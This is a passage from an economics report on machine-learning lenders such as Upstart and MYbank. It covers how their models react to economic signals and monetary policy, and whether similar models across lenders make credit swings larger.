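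Evidence from outside the company is limited but fairly reassuring for investors. In February 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) reviewed 13 securitisations of Upstart loans. It confirmed its ratings on 14 classes of notes, raised seven and lowered one, on which it expected investors to lose most of their principal. These ratings depend on the cushion that protects each class from losses as well as on the loans themselves. For a further $320 million pool that came to market in April, KBRA (2026) put the cushion behind the safest notes at about 66%. Investors with that much protection can do well even if the model has badly underestimated defaults, but holders of the riskiest part of the pool depend much more on the model.

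### The third quarter of 2025

Upstart's new system had its first well-documented test in the summer of 2025. The index began to climb in July and August and rose by almost 0.2 points before falling back. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers said the models approved fewer people, charged higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans.

Applications rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter, to over 2 million, but the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, so the number of loans rose by only 15%. Because the average loan was also 12% smaller, total lending rose by only about 1%.

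If the conversion rate had stayed at 23.9%, the same number of requests would have produced about 69,000 more loans, but the model probably caused only part of that difference. Upstart had started counting home loan applicants in the rate, which could explain up to half a percentage point of the fall. Its marketing also brought in more people who were unlikely to get a loan. Girouard nevertheless called the model's caution "pretty much the dominant driver".

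He also said that applicants with the best credit saw their rates rise a little, while refusals were concentrated among those with weak credit, the same pattern as in the table of invented rates. Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, added that approvals mattered most, because a refusal rules out a loan, while a higher rate only deters some applicants.

Part of the tightening came instead from borrowers repaying early more often, which Datta saw as a sign that their finances were improving. But a loan that earns 10 a year above funding costs brings in 20 over two years and only 15 if the borrower pays it off after 18 months, which leaves less to cover defaults on other loans. The model briefly raised interest rates to make up the difference.

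Girouard called the episode a "speed bump" and said the model was "maybe overreacting", which he thought better than reacting too little. Lending of $2.9 billion fell short of the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and the shares dropped by 14.8%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found the explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. On the call, a JPMorgan analyst pointed out that competitors LendingClub and SoFi had reported strong lending in the same quarter.

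### Signal or noise

Gu blamed some of the tightening on sampling error. Upstart has a lot of data, but its borrowers are a small sample of the US population, and by chance a few more of them may fall behind in a given month. He said new techniques had cut this error by about half and should therefore halve the unwanted monthly swings in the conversion rate.

A model that adjusts quickly is sensitive to chance. Suppose a group of 10,000 borrowers has 100 first missed payments in a normal month, and conditions are now bad enough to produce 130. The group's index should be 1.3, but chance alone will typically move the count by about 11 in either direction, and the index by 0.11. A lender can reduce this error by averaging several months, but then it takes longer to notice a real change.

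| | Latest month only | Average of the last four months |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error from chance | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Estimate one month after a true rise from 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Estimate two months after | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| Estimate four months after | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Upstart wants to respond separately to groups such as federal employees or service workers, but the error is larger for smaller groups. A lender can improve on a simple average by using data from similar groups, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the latest month's data.

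Chance is a weaker explanation for the rise in the index as a whole. Upstart had about 105,000 repayments due every day, or more than 3 million a month. If borrowers missed 1% of those, there would be around 30,000 missed payments, and chance would typically change that number by less than 1%. Errors in separate small groups would also partly cancel out. The rise of almost 0.2 points was much larger than chance would typically produce, so it probably came from a real but short-lived change in repayment, or from a measurement flaw that affected many groups at once.

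Later readings don't clearly support the idea of a false alarm either. When the index reached 1.50 in August 2026, Upstart said this was its highest level since January 2026, which implies that it had climbed back to about 1.5 or more within months of the "speed bump". The model may have detected early signs of a lasting problem, or the index may fluctuate a good deal. Comparing defaults on loans made in the summer of 2025 with defaults on loans made just before and after would help, but Upstart could do this only for the people it approved.

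Upstart's managers said they don't overrule the model, unlike the lenders who may have stopped trusting theirs in March 2020. But people at Upstart still chose how strongly the model should respond, and they made it respond less after one disappointing quarter. A lender under pressure to grow could do the same for worse reasons, treating an unwelcome warning as noise.

### What speed does to credit

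The argument for responding quickly is that a lender keeps making underpriced loans until it adjusts. Suppose a lender makes $1 billion of loans a month, and a rise in the index from 1.3 to 1.6 lifts the yearly loss rate from 5.2% to 6.4%. If the lender takes six months to adjust, it will have made $6 billion of underpriced loans, which lose an extra $72 million a year. Adjusting after one month would reduce the extra loss to $12 million a year.

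Avoiding these losses may also steady the supply of credit. In 2022, investors and lenders pulled back after the losses had occurred, and lending fell by more than half. In 2025, Upstart tightened early, kept its funders and lent about as much as in the previous quarter. Girouard argues that this responsiveness is a central reason funding partners trust the company. The comparison is suggestive, but the rise of almost 0.2 points in 2025 was a small fraction of the rise between 2021 and 2024, so nobody yet knows whether Upstart's partners would stay through a larger one.

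The drawback is that the lender withdraws credit just when borrowers' finances get worse. With the invented figures used above, a rise in the index from 1.4 to 1.6 lowers the highest acceptable long-run loss rate from 20% to 17.5%, and borrowers between those rates lose access at once. Refusing them saves investors money if the rise is real, since some would have defaulted, but if it is noise, they lose access for no good reason. Either way, the supply of credit moves with the latest data, while a slow lender, such as one caught in the retraining loop, keeps lending into the downturn and tightens later.

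Two features of Upstart's business soften the effect on the wider economy. Datta said that most people use its personal loans to refinance debt. Someone Upstart refuses often keeps her existing credit card balance. She pays more interest than she might have, but unlike a shop that can't buy stock, she doesn't have to cut her spending. Applicants can also go to competitors, some of which were growing in the third quarter of 2025. If Upstart misread the economy, other lenders could correct for it, though this would be harder if they all relied on the same signal.

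Upstart's lending also hasn't followed the usual economic cycle. The index rises when inflation and interest rates are high and people are saving little, which can happen without a recession. Lending fell by 62% in the year to late 2022, even though Datta described the labour market as at full employment ever since the lockdowns. Over that period, Upstart's lending followed the finances of its borrowers and funders rather than employment. Its current system has never been through a recession with heavy job losses, but in one, defaults and the index would presumably rise together, making the same mechanism procyclical.

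### Late 2026 and the planned bank

Lenders made 558,000 loans worth $4.2 billion through Upstart in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026), and loans in the third quarter were worth $4.12 billion, 44% more than a year before. The Upstart Macro Index was about 1.5, so this is another sign that a high reading doesn't prevent growth.

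Lending has fallen since the spring, however, from $58.2 million a day in May (Upstart, 2026) to $51.0 million in July. By October it was $48.1 million a day, although that month's total was still 21% above the previous October's (Upstart, 2026). The company cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu told investors that the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook (StockStory, 2026).

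The index probably explains only part of the slowdown. It was 1.49 in early July and about the same in early October, then rose to 1.53 in early November. In the invented example, that rise lowers the highest acceptable long-run loss rate only from 18.8% to 18.3%. Ehsan (2026), in *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*, notes that daily lending fell 9% between September and October. The article also points to inflation of 3.7% and an upper limit of 4% on the Federal Reserve's policy rate, which make outside funding more expensive. If funding costs raised the lender's required margin from 8% to 9%, the highest acceptable loss rate would fall by a further 0.7 points, more than the 0.5-point drop caused by the index. Upstart also usually lends a little less in the last months of the year.

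Outsiders will find it harder to tell these causes apart in future, because Upstart is dropping the conversion rate from its reports. Managers said the rate depends too much on the mix of applicants, which is a fair criticism. But it was the best public sign of when Upstart was tightening credit. The total lent is a less clear sign because it depends on demand as well as supply.

The largest change ahead is in who makes the loans. *Upstart Receives Conditional OCC Approval for Bank Charter* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, conditionally approved a national bank called Upstart Bank in July 2026. Upstart still needs final approvals. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports that the new bank would become the platform's main lender, displacing the partner banks that now formally make the loans, while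 the investors who buy loans would keep their role.

With insured deposits, the bank could keep lending for a time if loan buyers withdrew as they did in 2022, but it would need its own capital to do so. If it had to hold equity worth 10% of its loans, holding a quarter's loans of $4.1 billion would take $410 million. The whole company had $744 million of equity in September 2025, some of which already supported the $1.2 billion of loans on its books, so Upstart could fund less than two quarters of lending at its current pace. Deposits would give it time to find new buyers, but in a long recession its lending would still depend mainly on investors.

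## Monetary policy when lenders use data instead of collateral

Upstart's lending fell by more than half in 2022, when its borrowers were defaulting more often and its investors were pulling back, so outsiders could not easily tell which had caused the fall. Changes in central bank interest rates make cleaner tests because they recur, anyone can measure them, and they reach every lender in a country at once. They also matter because central banks raise rates to cool credit booms and cut them to revive lending in slumps.

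### The credit channel

Higher interest rates discourage borrowing by making loans more expensive. They also reduce how much lenders are willing to lend, an effect called the credit channel, and part of this effect works through collateral. Suppose a building earns rent of 5 a year. Investors who want a 5% return will pay 100 for it, and investors who want 5.25% will pay about 95. A bank that lends 80% of the building's value then cuts its limit from 80 to about 76, although the tenant pays the same rent. The lower limit can set off the financial accelerator.

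The credit channel also works through the lender's own funding. When the central bank raises rates, banks pay more for the money they borrow, so some lend less.

When a lender takes no property as security, monetary policy still affects its lending through funding, but not through collateral values. Lending based on sales data adds a new channel. Higher rates make customers spend less, so merchants' sales fall and the lender may cut their credit limits.

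Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong and lending is growing anyway, so comparing lending before and after a rate change doesn't isolate the effect of the change. One solution is to use only the part of each change that investors did not expect. If investors expect a rise of 0.25 percentage points and the central bank announces 0.5, the surprise is 0.25.

### Borrowing against a place on a platform

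In *Big Techs and the Credit Channel of Monetary Policy*, De Fiore, Gambacorta and Manea (2023) examine how the credit channel changes when a platform lends alongside banks. All three are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and Gambacorta also worked on the Ant Group study.

In the model, suppliers sell to retailers through a platform that a big tech company runs. Each quarter, 5% of suppliers with a buyer lose that buyer. Suppliers without a buyer look for one, and find one more easily when more retailers are searching and when the platform is better at matching the two sides.

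A supplier with a buyer has to pay its workers before it makes any sales. It borrows the wage bill at the start of the quarter and repays it at the end. If it can't borrow enough, it hires fewer people and produces less.

The supplier could run off with the money, so each lender limits its loan to what the supplier would lose by defaulting. A bank can seize property:

bank loan ≤ ν × q·k

Here k is the amount of property the supplier owns, q is the price the bank expects it to fetch next quarter, and ν is the share of that value that supports a loan. This is the familiar collateral limit. The platform can't seize property, but it can exclude the supplier:

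platform loan ≤ b × V

V is the value today of all the profits the supplier expects from staying on the platform, counting the quarters with a buyer and the quarters spent looking for one. The letter b stands for the share of V that supports a loan. It is below one because an excluded supplier can still sell some of its goods elsewhere. The supplier can borrow from both lenders, so its wage bill can't exceed the sum of the two limits:

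wage bill ≤ b·V + ν·q·k

In the first version of the model, b is 2% and exclusion is permanent, so a supplier whose place on the platform is worth 1,000 can borrow 20 from the platform. De Fiore, Gambacorta and Manea (2024), in *Big Tech Credit and the Macroeconomy*, assume instead that the platform lets defaulters back after three years, since it would lose their fees if it banned them forever. A supplier excluded for three years loses about 114 of the 1,000, so with b at 30% it can borrow about 34.

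When interest rates rise, households spend less, and because wages adjust slowly, employment and output fall. Property prices also fall, which lowers the bank's credit limit, so suppliers already borrowing up to that limit must cut their wage bills further. If part of their borrowing is based on V instead, the size of this further cut depends on whether V falls by more or less than property prices.

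### How much platform credit softens a rate rise

De Fiore and colleagues estimated how US commercial property prices and online retail sales reacted to surprise interest rate rises between late 1999 and mid-2016. Property prices initially fell more than online sales. The researchers then chose values for the model so that its responses would follow a similar pattern.

*Big Tech, Financial Intermediation and the Macroeconomy* (De Fiore, Cornelli and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest results. It compares an economy with only bank credit to one in which the platform supplies about 40% of credit. After a surprise rate rise of 0.25 percentage points, bank credit in the first economy fell by 1.71%. In the second, platform credit fell by 0.68%, bank credit by 1.41% and total credit by 1.09%. Bank credit also fell less there because suppliers relied less on property as collateral, which weakened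 the accelerator.

These are the falls in output in the quarter of the rate rise, in per cent, for the two 2024 versions of the model.

| How well the platform matches buyers and sellers | June version, banks only | June version, with platform credit | November version, banks only | November version, with platform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Moderately | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
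| Very well | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

When the platform matches poorly, platform credit reduces the fall in output by 16% in one version and 20% in the other. The size of the fall differs almost fourfold between the versions, which use different values and a different rule for how the central bank sets rates. The percentage reductions are therefore more informative than the size of the fall in either version.

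The accelerator first strengthens and then disappears as the platform gets better at matching suppliers with buyers. De Fiore and colleagues explain that when matching is poor, suppliers expect to spend long periods without a buyer, paying fees that do not change with the economy, so the value of their place on the platform moves little in a downturn. When matching improves, that value depends more on current profits, so the platform's credit limit falls almost as much as the bank's. If matching improves much further, suppliers can borrow all they need, and a lower limit no longer restricts them.

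These results have three weaknesses as forecasts. One is that they assume the platform supplies 40% of all credit. The researchers estimate that big tech companies lent $6.7 billion in the United States in 2020, a negligible share of credit, and about 7.5% of GDP in China in 2023, which is large but still far from 40% of all credit. If the platform's share were 4%, the softening would probably be about a tenth as large.

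Online sales may also be a poor stand-in for merchants' profits, which the platform's credit limit depends on. The researchers would have preferred profit data, but no long enough series exists. If a shop with sales of 100 and costs of 90 loses 5 in sales and cuts costs by only 3, its profit falls by 20%. Online retailers were also taking customers from ordinary shops throughout the period, so their sales may have held up better than sales on a mature platform would.

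The June version matches the large fall in property prices only with a very low value of ν, at which suppliers can borrow just 1% of the value of their property to pay wages. The researchers acknowledge that matching the data fully would require a value of ν below the plausible range.

A weaker response to interest rates helps stability most when the rate change itself is the disturbance. During a credit boom, it can make the economy less stable. In the November version, the central bank would have to raise rates by about 0.31 percentage points instead of 0.25 to cool the economy as much as before, or the boom would last longer.

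### Whether the effect lasts longer

In the 2023 version, platform credit weakened output's initial response to a rate change but made the effect last longer. A long, mild slump can reduce total output more than a short, sharp one. For example, if output is 0.3% lower for one quarter and 0.15% lower for the next, the total loss is 0.45% of a quarter's output. If it is 0.2% lower for four quarters, the loss is 0.8%.

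The effect likely lasts longer because trading relationships take time to rebuild. Suppose 100 suppliers on a platform have buyers and 50 are looking for one. In a normal quarter, 5 lose their buyer and 5 find one. If a rate rise makes retailers search less, so that only 3 suppliers find a buyer, 98 have buyers at the end of the quarter. Even if searching then returns to normal, with one in ten of the suppliers who are looking finding a buyer each quarter, about half of the shortfall remains a year later. Until it closes, suppliers' profits stay lower, and so do the platform's credit limits for them. Property prices, by contrast, can recover as soon as investors expect interest rates to fall.

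The softer first response appears in all three versions of the paper, but the claim about persistence is much less secure. In the 2023 estimates for the United States, property prices fell further than online sales but recovered sooner. In 2024 the researchers added more controls, such as unemployment and industrial production, and property prices then kept reacting more strongly than sales over time. They dropped the claim about persistence from the summary of the June 2024 version. They also wrote there that platform credit reduces the fall in bank credit only at first, and that they were changing the model to match the more lasting response of property prices.

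### Falls in demand, trouble at banks and trouble at the platform

In De Fiore and colleagues' model, platform credit also softens a recession that starts when households become less willing to spend. A shock of half a percentage point to that willingness has exactly the same effect on credit and output as the 0.25-point rate rise, so platform credit softens the recession by the same 16% to 20%. A limit tied to sales can therefore be steadier than a collateral limit even when customers cut their spending, which is when two of the cases above suggest sales-based lending should do worst. However, this result depends on the platform lending against years of expected profits. A lender that sets limits at two months of recent sales would cut them far more, because a bad quarter affects recent sales much more than it affects years of expected profits.

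Productivity shocks also have a smaller effect when a platform lends alongside banks. In the June version, a typical improvement in technology raises output by 1.79% with banks alone and by 1.63% when a platform that matches poorly also lends, so the boom is about 9% smaller.

The November version adds a shock in which banks suddenly lend less against the same property. If only banks lend, credit and output fall. If a platform also lends, its credit grows, because cheaper property raises suppliers' profits and makes their place on the platform more valuable. De Fiore and colleagues call this a "spare tyre" for the economy. Ben-David and colleagues found that credit from US online lenders shrank in March 2020, but those lenders were short of money or had stopped trusting their models, and the platform De Fiore and colleagues model has neither problem.

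None of the three versions includes a shock to the platform itself, but the borrowing limit shows how one would affect credit. If merchants expect a rival to take a quarter of the platform's trade, V falls from 1,000 to 750 and the limit in the example above drops from 34 to about 26. A good rival also makes exclusion less harmful. If b falls from 30% to 20% as well, the limit is about 17. Every merchant on the platform would lose half of this credit at once, even with no change in property prices or consumer spending.

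### Evidence from 19 economies

*Fintech vs bank credit* (Cornelli, De Fiore and colleagues, 2023) tests whether fintech credit responds less than bank credit to monetary policy, using yearly data from 2005 to 2020 for 18 countries and the euro area. Its measure of fintech credit includes loans by big tech companies and loans that online marketplaces arrange between savers and borrowers.

They used a panel vector autoregression, which predicts this year's value of each variable from last year's values of all of them. The variables were property prices, GDP, consumer prices, bank credit, fintech credit and the short-term interest rate. To separate cause from effect, they assumed that central banks respond to the other variables within the same year, but that those variables respond to interest rates only from the next year.

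After a rate rise of 1.1 points, bank credit fell by 1.8% in the first year and a further 0.8% in the second. Property prices fell by 0.5% and then 0.4%. Fintech credit showed no significant response. The pattern held when Cornelli and colleagues changed the order in which the two kinds of credit could affect each other, and when they added the shares companies issued on stock markets. The researchers suggest that fintech lenders depend less on collateral, and that borrowers turn to them when banks tighten.

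The finding fits the model, but it is weak evidence that fintech credit does not respond to interest rates. Fintech credit grew by about 46% a year on average in the sample, and its growth was more than five times as variable as bank credit growth. With roughly 250 observations, chance alone could move the estimated response by something like 4 percentage points. Fintech credit could therefore have fallen as much as bank credit without the researchers detecting it. They also had too little data to study rich and developing countries separately.

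By the same estimates, fintech credit accounted for only about 2% of the variation in GDP up to 2020, compared with almost a quarter for bank credit.

*Financial Technologies and the Effectiveness of Monetary Policy Transmission* (Hasan, Kwak and Li, 2020) compares Chinese regions and finds that changes in monetary policy had less effect on GDP, consumer prices and house prices where people had adopted more financial technology. The biggest difference was in the effect on bank loan growth. Possible causes listed in the paper include looser financial constraints, competition and lenders avoiding regulation.

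*The fintech lending channel of monetary policy* (Franco, 2024) found that fintech mortgage lenders in the United States speed up the effect of monetary policy on mortgage rates but weaken its effect on the volume of mortgages. These loans are all secured by houses, so a lack of collateral can't explain the difference.

### Chinese firms that borrow from both kinds of lender

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer with more detailed data in *BigTech Credit and Monetary Policy Transmission*. They took a 10% random sample of MYbank's business customers, kept about 340,000 active firms, and followed them monthly from 2017 to 2019. The firms' sales averaged about $1,600 a month, and the data included their loans from both MYbank and ordinary banks.

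They measured monetary policy by the monthly change in the interest rate on seven-day collateralized loans between Chinese banks. They then compared how the two kinds of lender treated the same firm in the same month, as the Ant Group study had done.

When the rate fell by a typical monthly amount, just under 0.1 percentage points, the probability of a firm getting its first loan from MYbank rose by 0.25 percentage points more than the probability of it getting its first loan from a bank. The gap was larger for firms that sold online, and when MYbank was compared with secured bank lending. Among firms that already borrowed from both, the size of new loans from each responded about equally. Huang and colleagues conclude that big tech lending amplifies monetary policy, mainly by bringing in new borrowers. They also found that the sales of firms using MYbank credit responded more strongly to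 policy.

The researchers attribute the gap to MYbank's better information and risk management. They later added a theory of this in *BigTech Credit, Small Business, and Monetary Policy Transmission* (2022, revised 2024). In the theory, lenders dislike not knowing the odds, and a big tech lender knows more about small firms than a bank does. Suppose a small firm would pay 10 in interest. MYbank thinks it would lose between 5 and 7 on such a loan, and a bank thinks it would lose between 2 and 12. If both plan for the worst case, MYbank has 3 left to cover its funding, so it refuses the loan when funding costs 3.2 and makes it when a small rate cut lowers that to 2.9. The bank refuses either way because its worst-case loss exceeds the interest. In this version, Huang and colleagues found the stronger response in new borrowers when policy was easing, and still no significant difference in loan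 amounts.

MYbank's stronger response to monetary policy could also come from how it is funded. It borrows heavily from other banks at rates that follow policy closely, while ordinary banks have deposits whose cost changes slowly. A rate cut therefore lowers MYbank's costs sooner, and it would lend more even if its data were no better than an ordinary bank's.

The gap may also partly reflect MYbank's larger number of borrowers. In an average month, 5.8% of the firms used MYbank credit and 1.3% used bank credit. If a rate cut raised both shares by 5%, MYbank's would rise by 0.29 percentage points and the banks' by about 0.07. That gap of 0.22 points is almost as large as the one Huang and colleagues found, even though both shares grew by the same percentage. The example is only a rough guide because it counts all firms that borrow, not only new borrowers.

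The sample has 15 million rows but only 36 monthly changes in the interest rate. MYbank was signing up shops with QR codes throughout, and a burst of sign-ups during a few months of falling rates could produce the same result. One estimate looks too large for interest rates to explain. When Huang and colleagues added up lending by city, a fall in the rate of just under 0.1 percentage points went with about 42% more MYbank credit relative to bank credit.

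### How the two findings fit together

Cornelli and colleagues measured total lending, while the strongest evidence from China concerns who gets a first loan. After a rate rise, a platform can become more selective about new customers while its existing customers keep borrowing. Firms that banks have turned away may also apply to it. Total platform credit could then stay flat even though the platform had tightened its standards.

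The direction of the rate change may matter too. The cross-country estimates combine rate rises and cuts into one average response. If big tech lenders differ from banks mainly when rates fall, they would add to credit growth then without cutting back more than banks do when rates rise. That would help small firms but make credit booms larger.

In the model, platform credit softens the effect of a rate rise because each supplier's credit limit falls less. Huang and colleagues found no difference between lenders in how much existing customers borrowed, but this is only indirect evidence about the model because MYbank's borrowers rarely reach their limits.

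There is therefore better evidence that lending based on data weakens the link between property prices and credit than that it weakens the link between interest rates and credit. A forecaster would need to know how much of a lender's growth comes from new customers and how quickly its funding costs follow the central bank's rate.

### Defaults and funding

Nobody defaults in De Fiore and colleagues' model, because each lender sets its credit limit so that repaying is always worthwhile for the borrower. The lenders therefore have no default predictions to get wrong and no models to retrain. A real platform lender has to estimate who will repay, so the retraining loop can make its limits swing. The model's softer response does not include this swing.

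MYbank's record shows that defaults are a significant omission. Its share of bad loans rose from 1.23% in 2017 to 2.28% in 2023, according to figures that De Fiore and colleagues collected. Across Chinese banks, the share for small-business loans fell from 5.85% to 2.18% by April 2022. MYbank's advantage had almost vanished by then, although the banks' figures cover much larger loans.

The model also leaves out the cost of platform credit. Its loans last less than a quarter and carry no interest, so a rate rise can't make them more expensive. MYbank charged small firms an average of 17.7% in 2017, about 11 points more than banks did. By 2023 it charged 8.2%, which was 3.5 points more than banks. A lender with a wide margin can absorb a rise in its own costs, but one with a narrow margin has to pass it on or turn some borrowers away. MYbank may therefore respond more strongly to interest rates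 now than it did in the 2017–2019 data.

The platform in the model also never runs out of money, because its owners always leave it enough to make every loan that borrowers have reason to repay. This assumption is plausible for a rich technology company that lends its own cash. Before the pandemic, equity funded 52% of the assets of big tech companies, compared with 8% at the largest global banks. The assumption is less plausible for a lender such as MYbank, which raises most of its money from other banks and by selling certificates of deposit. Securities backed by Ant's loans made up almost a third of all Chinese securitisation in 2017. In a banking crisis, banks would probably lend less to MYbank and buy fewer of these securities, so platform credit could shrink, whereas in the model it replaces bank loans.

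## When many lenders use similar models

When Upstart tightened credit in the summer of 2025, some of the people it refused could probably borrow from competitors. One lender's mistake matters little to the economy unless other lenders make it at the same time. Shared data and software could make such simultaneous mistakes more likely, and bank capital rules can turn them into a larger cut in lending.

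### How errors add up

A lender's error is the default rate it predicts minus the rate that occurs. Across many lenders, some predictions are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. They cancel less when they move together more closely.

Take N lenders of equal size. Each lender's error has variance σ², so σ is the typical size of an error. Any two lenders' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ², one for each lender, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each lender paired with every other. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

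σ² × [N + N(N − 1)ρ] / N² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 50 lenders, the variance of the average error is 0.118σ² if ρ is 0.1 and 0.804σ² if ρ is 0.8. If a typical lender is wrong by 2 percentage points, the average across all 50 is typically wrong by about 0.7 points when ρ is 0.1 and 1.8 points when ρ is 0.8. Adding lenders hardly reduces this error when the correlation is high. With 1,000 lenders and a ρ of 0.8, the average is still typically wrong by about 1.8 points.

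When lenders differ in size, the sum of their squared market shares replaces 1/N. If one lender makes half of all loans and 49 others share the rest, that sum is about 0.26. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the typical average error rises from 0.7 to 1.1 points, so a dominant lender can cause some of the same harm as a shared model.

A high correlation isn't always a bad sign, however. Each lender's error has a part that all lenders share, such as failing to foresee a fall in house prices, and a part of its own. The correlation is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part, so it rises if lenders make fewer mistakes of their own.

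| 50 lenders | Variance of shared part | Variance of own part | Correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 points |
| Each lender improves its own model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 points |
| All buy a model with the same flaw | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 points |

The last two rows have the same correlation, but only the flawed model makes total lending less accurate. Showing a danger to the economy therefore requires evidence that lenders' shared errors have grown, not only that their predictions have become more alike.

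The formula also leaves out the swings that occur when lenders correctly predict a recession and all tighten together.

### The case for more similar errors, and the reply

Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that wide use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile. Models built on the same datasets are likely to produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", they wrote in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan. They compared this with the reliance on three rating agencies before the 2008 crisis.

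Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, describe how institutions' models could become similar even if no two institutions buy the same product. Institutions want the best methods, so they settle on a small set of techniques that work well most of the time and share the same blind spots. Good results in calm years lead them to trust the models and take more risk. Because the models use the same public data, a shock causes their estimates to change in the same direction at once.

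Their main example is the summer of 2007, when the algorithms of quantitative hedge funds sold the same assets together and pushed prices down. Lenders affect one another more slowly. A fund's sale immediately lowers the value of what other funds hold, but a refused loan affects other lenders only when the applicant tries them, or when her business buys less from their customers. Daníelsson and colleagues reason from how institutions behave and don't measure the effect. In the later *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann allow that AI could also stabilise the system, depending on the objectives people give it and the severity of the shock.

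One objection is that lenders' models differ more than this argument suggests. MYbank has payment records that no competitor can buy, and each online lender has its own loan history. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual applicants. This is called model multiplicity, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) lists it among the findings on shared algorithms. For example, one model may refuse a café with little savings while another refuses a builder with irregular income, even though both make the same number of mistakes.

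Such disagreement protects individual borrowers. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five will refuse only about one sound applicant in 3,000. If they all use one better model that wrongly refuses 10%, all five will refuse the same one in ten. But varied models also make it easier for weak applicants to get a loan. If each lender refuses 80% of weak applicants, about two thirds of them will find at least one that accepts them.

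Disagreement about individual borrowers does much less to steady total lending, because it mostly cancels out. Total lending moves when lenders misjudge the overall level of defaults, and they can share that error while disagreeing about almost every borrower. In the LendingClub test by Shoeibi and colleagues, three different algorithms trained on the same loans all predicted too few later defaults, by about the same margin.

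Varying the years of data that lenders train on would therefore reduce their shared error the most. Lenders with different inputs and algorithms can still make the same error if all their records begin after the last recession, as may be true of a generation of young fintechs.

Lenders' judgements were also not independent before machine learning. Loan officers can share the optimism that Bordalo and colleagues found among professional forecasters, and by 2001 most eligible US mortgages went through Freddie Mac's or Fannie Mae's software. The correlation of 0.1 in the example is an assumption, and the true figure before machine learning may have been much higher.

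### What the evidence on credit shows

There is little direct evidence on credit. Upstart is the clearest current case of a shared model, used by more than 100 banks and credit unions. For loans made through Upstart, these lenders behave almost like a single lender, and a rise in Upstart's index tightens credit at all of them. But their combined lending is a small part of US consumer credit, and competitors don't use the same model.

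Nobody seems to have published a count of how many lenders rely on each credit model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses. Few of the authorities collected anything on correlations linked to AI. The board concluded that direct indicators were not available and that there was little empirical evidence of an effect on markets. It suggested counting the institutions that use each common model or data source, but a count could mislead because some firms told authorities that a bought model they had modified was "internally developed", while others classed such models as third-party.

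The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described the use of AI in credit risk management as "still in its infancy" in aggregate, although some lenders already used gradient boosting to score and price loans. This suggests that shared machine learning errors could not yet have had much effect on British lending. In the 2024 survey behind the publication, around half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, which would make a shared flaw harder to find.

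Conventional credit scores offer some evidence of a shared weakness. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), which uses the credit records of 50 million US consumers, found that the widely used VantageScore 3.0 predicted later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Every lender that relies on the score has this weakness, but it mainly affects which applicants get loans and need not make total lending rise and fall.

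Most research on applicants who are rejected everywhere is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used records from the assessment company pymetrics and found that people who made several applications were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than a baseline would predict. An experiment by Bommasani and colleagues, summarised in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), found that outcomes were more alike when decision-makers shared models and training data. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed theoretically that a shared algorithm can worsen decisions overall even if it is more accurate for each user. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single algorithm raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere.

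These studies matter less for the credit cycle than for fairness. Five lenders that reject the same tenth of applicants every year shut those people out, but their total lending is steady. To test for a shared cyclical error, a supervisor could ask lenders to score the same anonymous credit files every year, then compare each lender's predicted default rate with the actual rate. The platform that Ben-David and colleagues studied sends each application to several lenders, so it could use its records to measure how often lenders agree and whether they agree more in bad times. Its lenders withdrew together in March 2020, but a shared shortage of funding could explain that just as well as similar models could.

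### From a higher estimate to less lending

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses. Under the international Basel rules, some large banks use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they need. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that defaults are low in an upturn and high in a downturn, so capital requirements calculated from them are too. Banks can therefore lend more in good times and less in bad times with the same capital.

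Banks must also set aside provisions for expected losses, and these provisions reduce profits and therefore capital. Under the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use, a bank provides for the next year's expected losses on a healthy loan. If the borrower's risk rises significantly, the bank must provide for the losses expected over the loan's remaining life.

Suppose a bank has ordinary unsecured loans to companies totaling 1,000 and just enough capital to meet the Basel minimum. It expects to lose 45% of any loan that defaults. Its model then raises the estimated yearly chance of default from 1% to 2%, and a third of the loans, with three years left to run, move to lifetime provisions.

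| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly chance of default | 1% | 2% |
| Capital required for each 100 lent | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Provisions | 4.5 | 15 |
| Capital | 74 | 63.5 |
| Loans that this capital can support | 1,000 | 690 |

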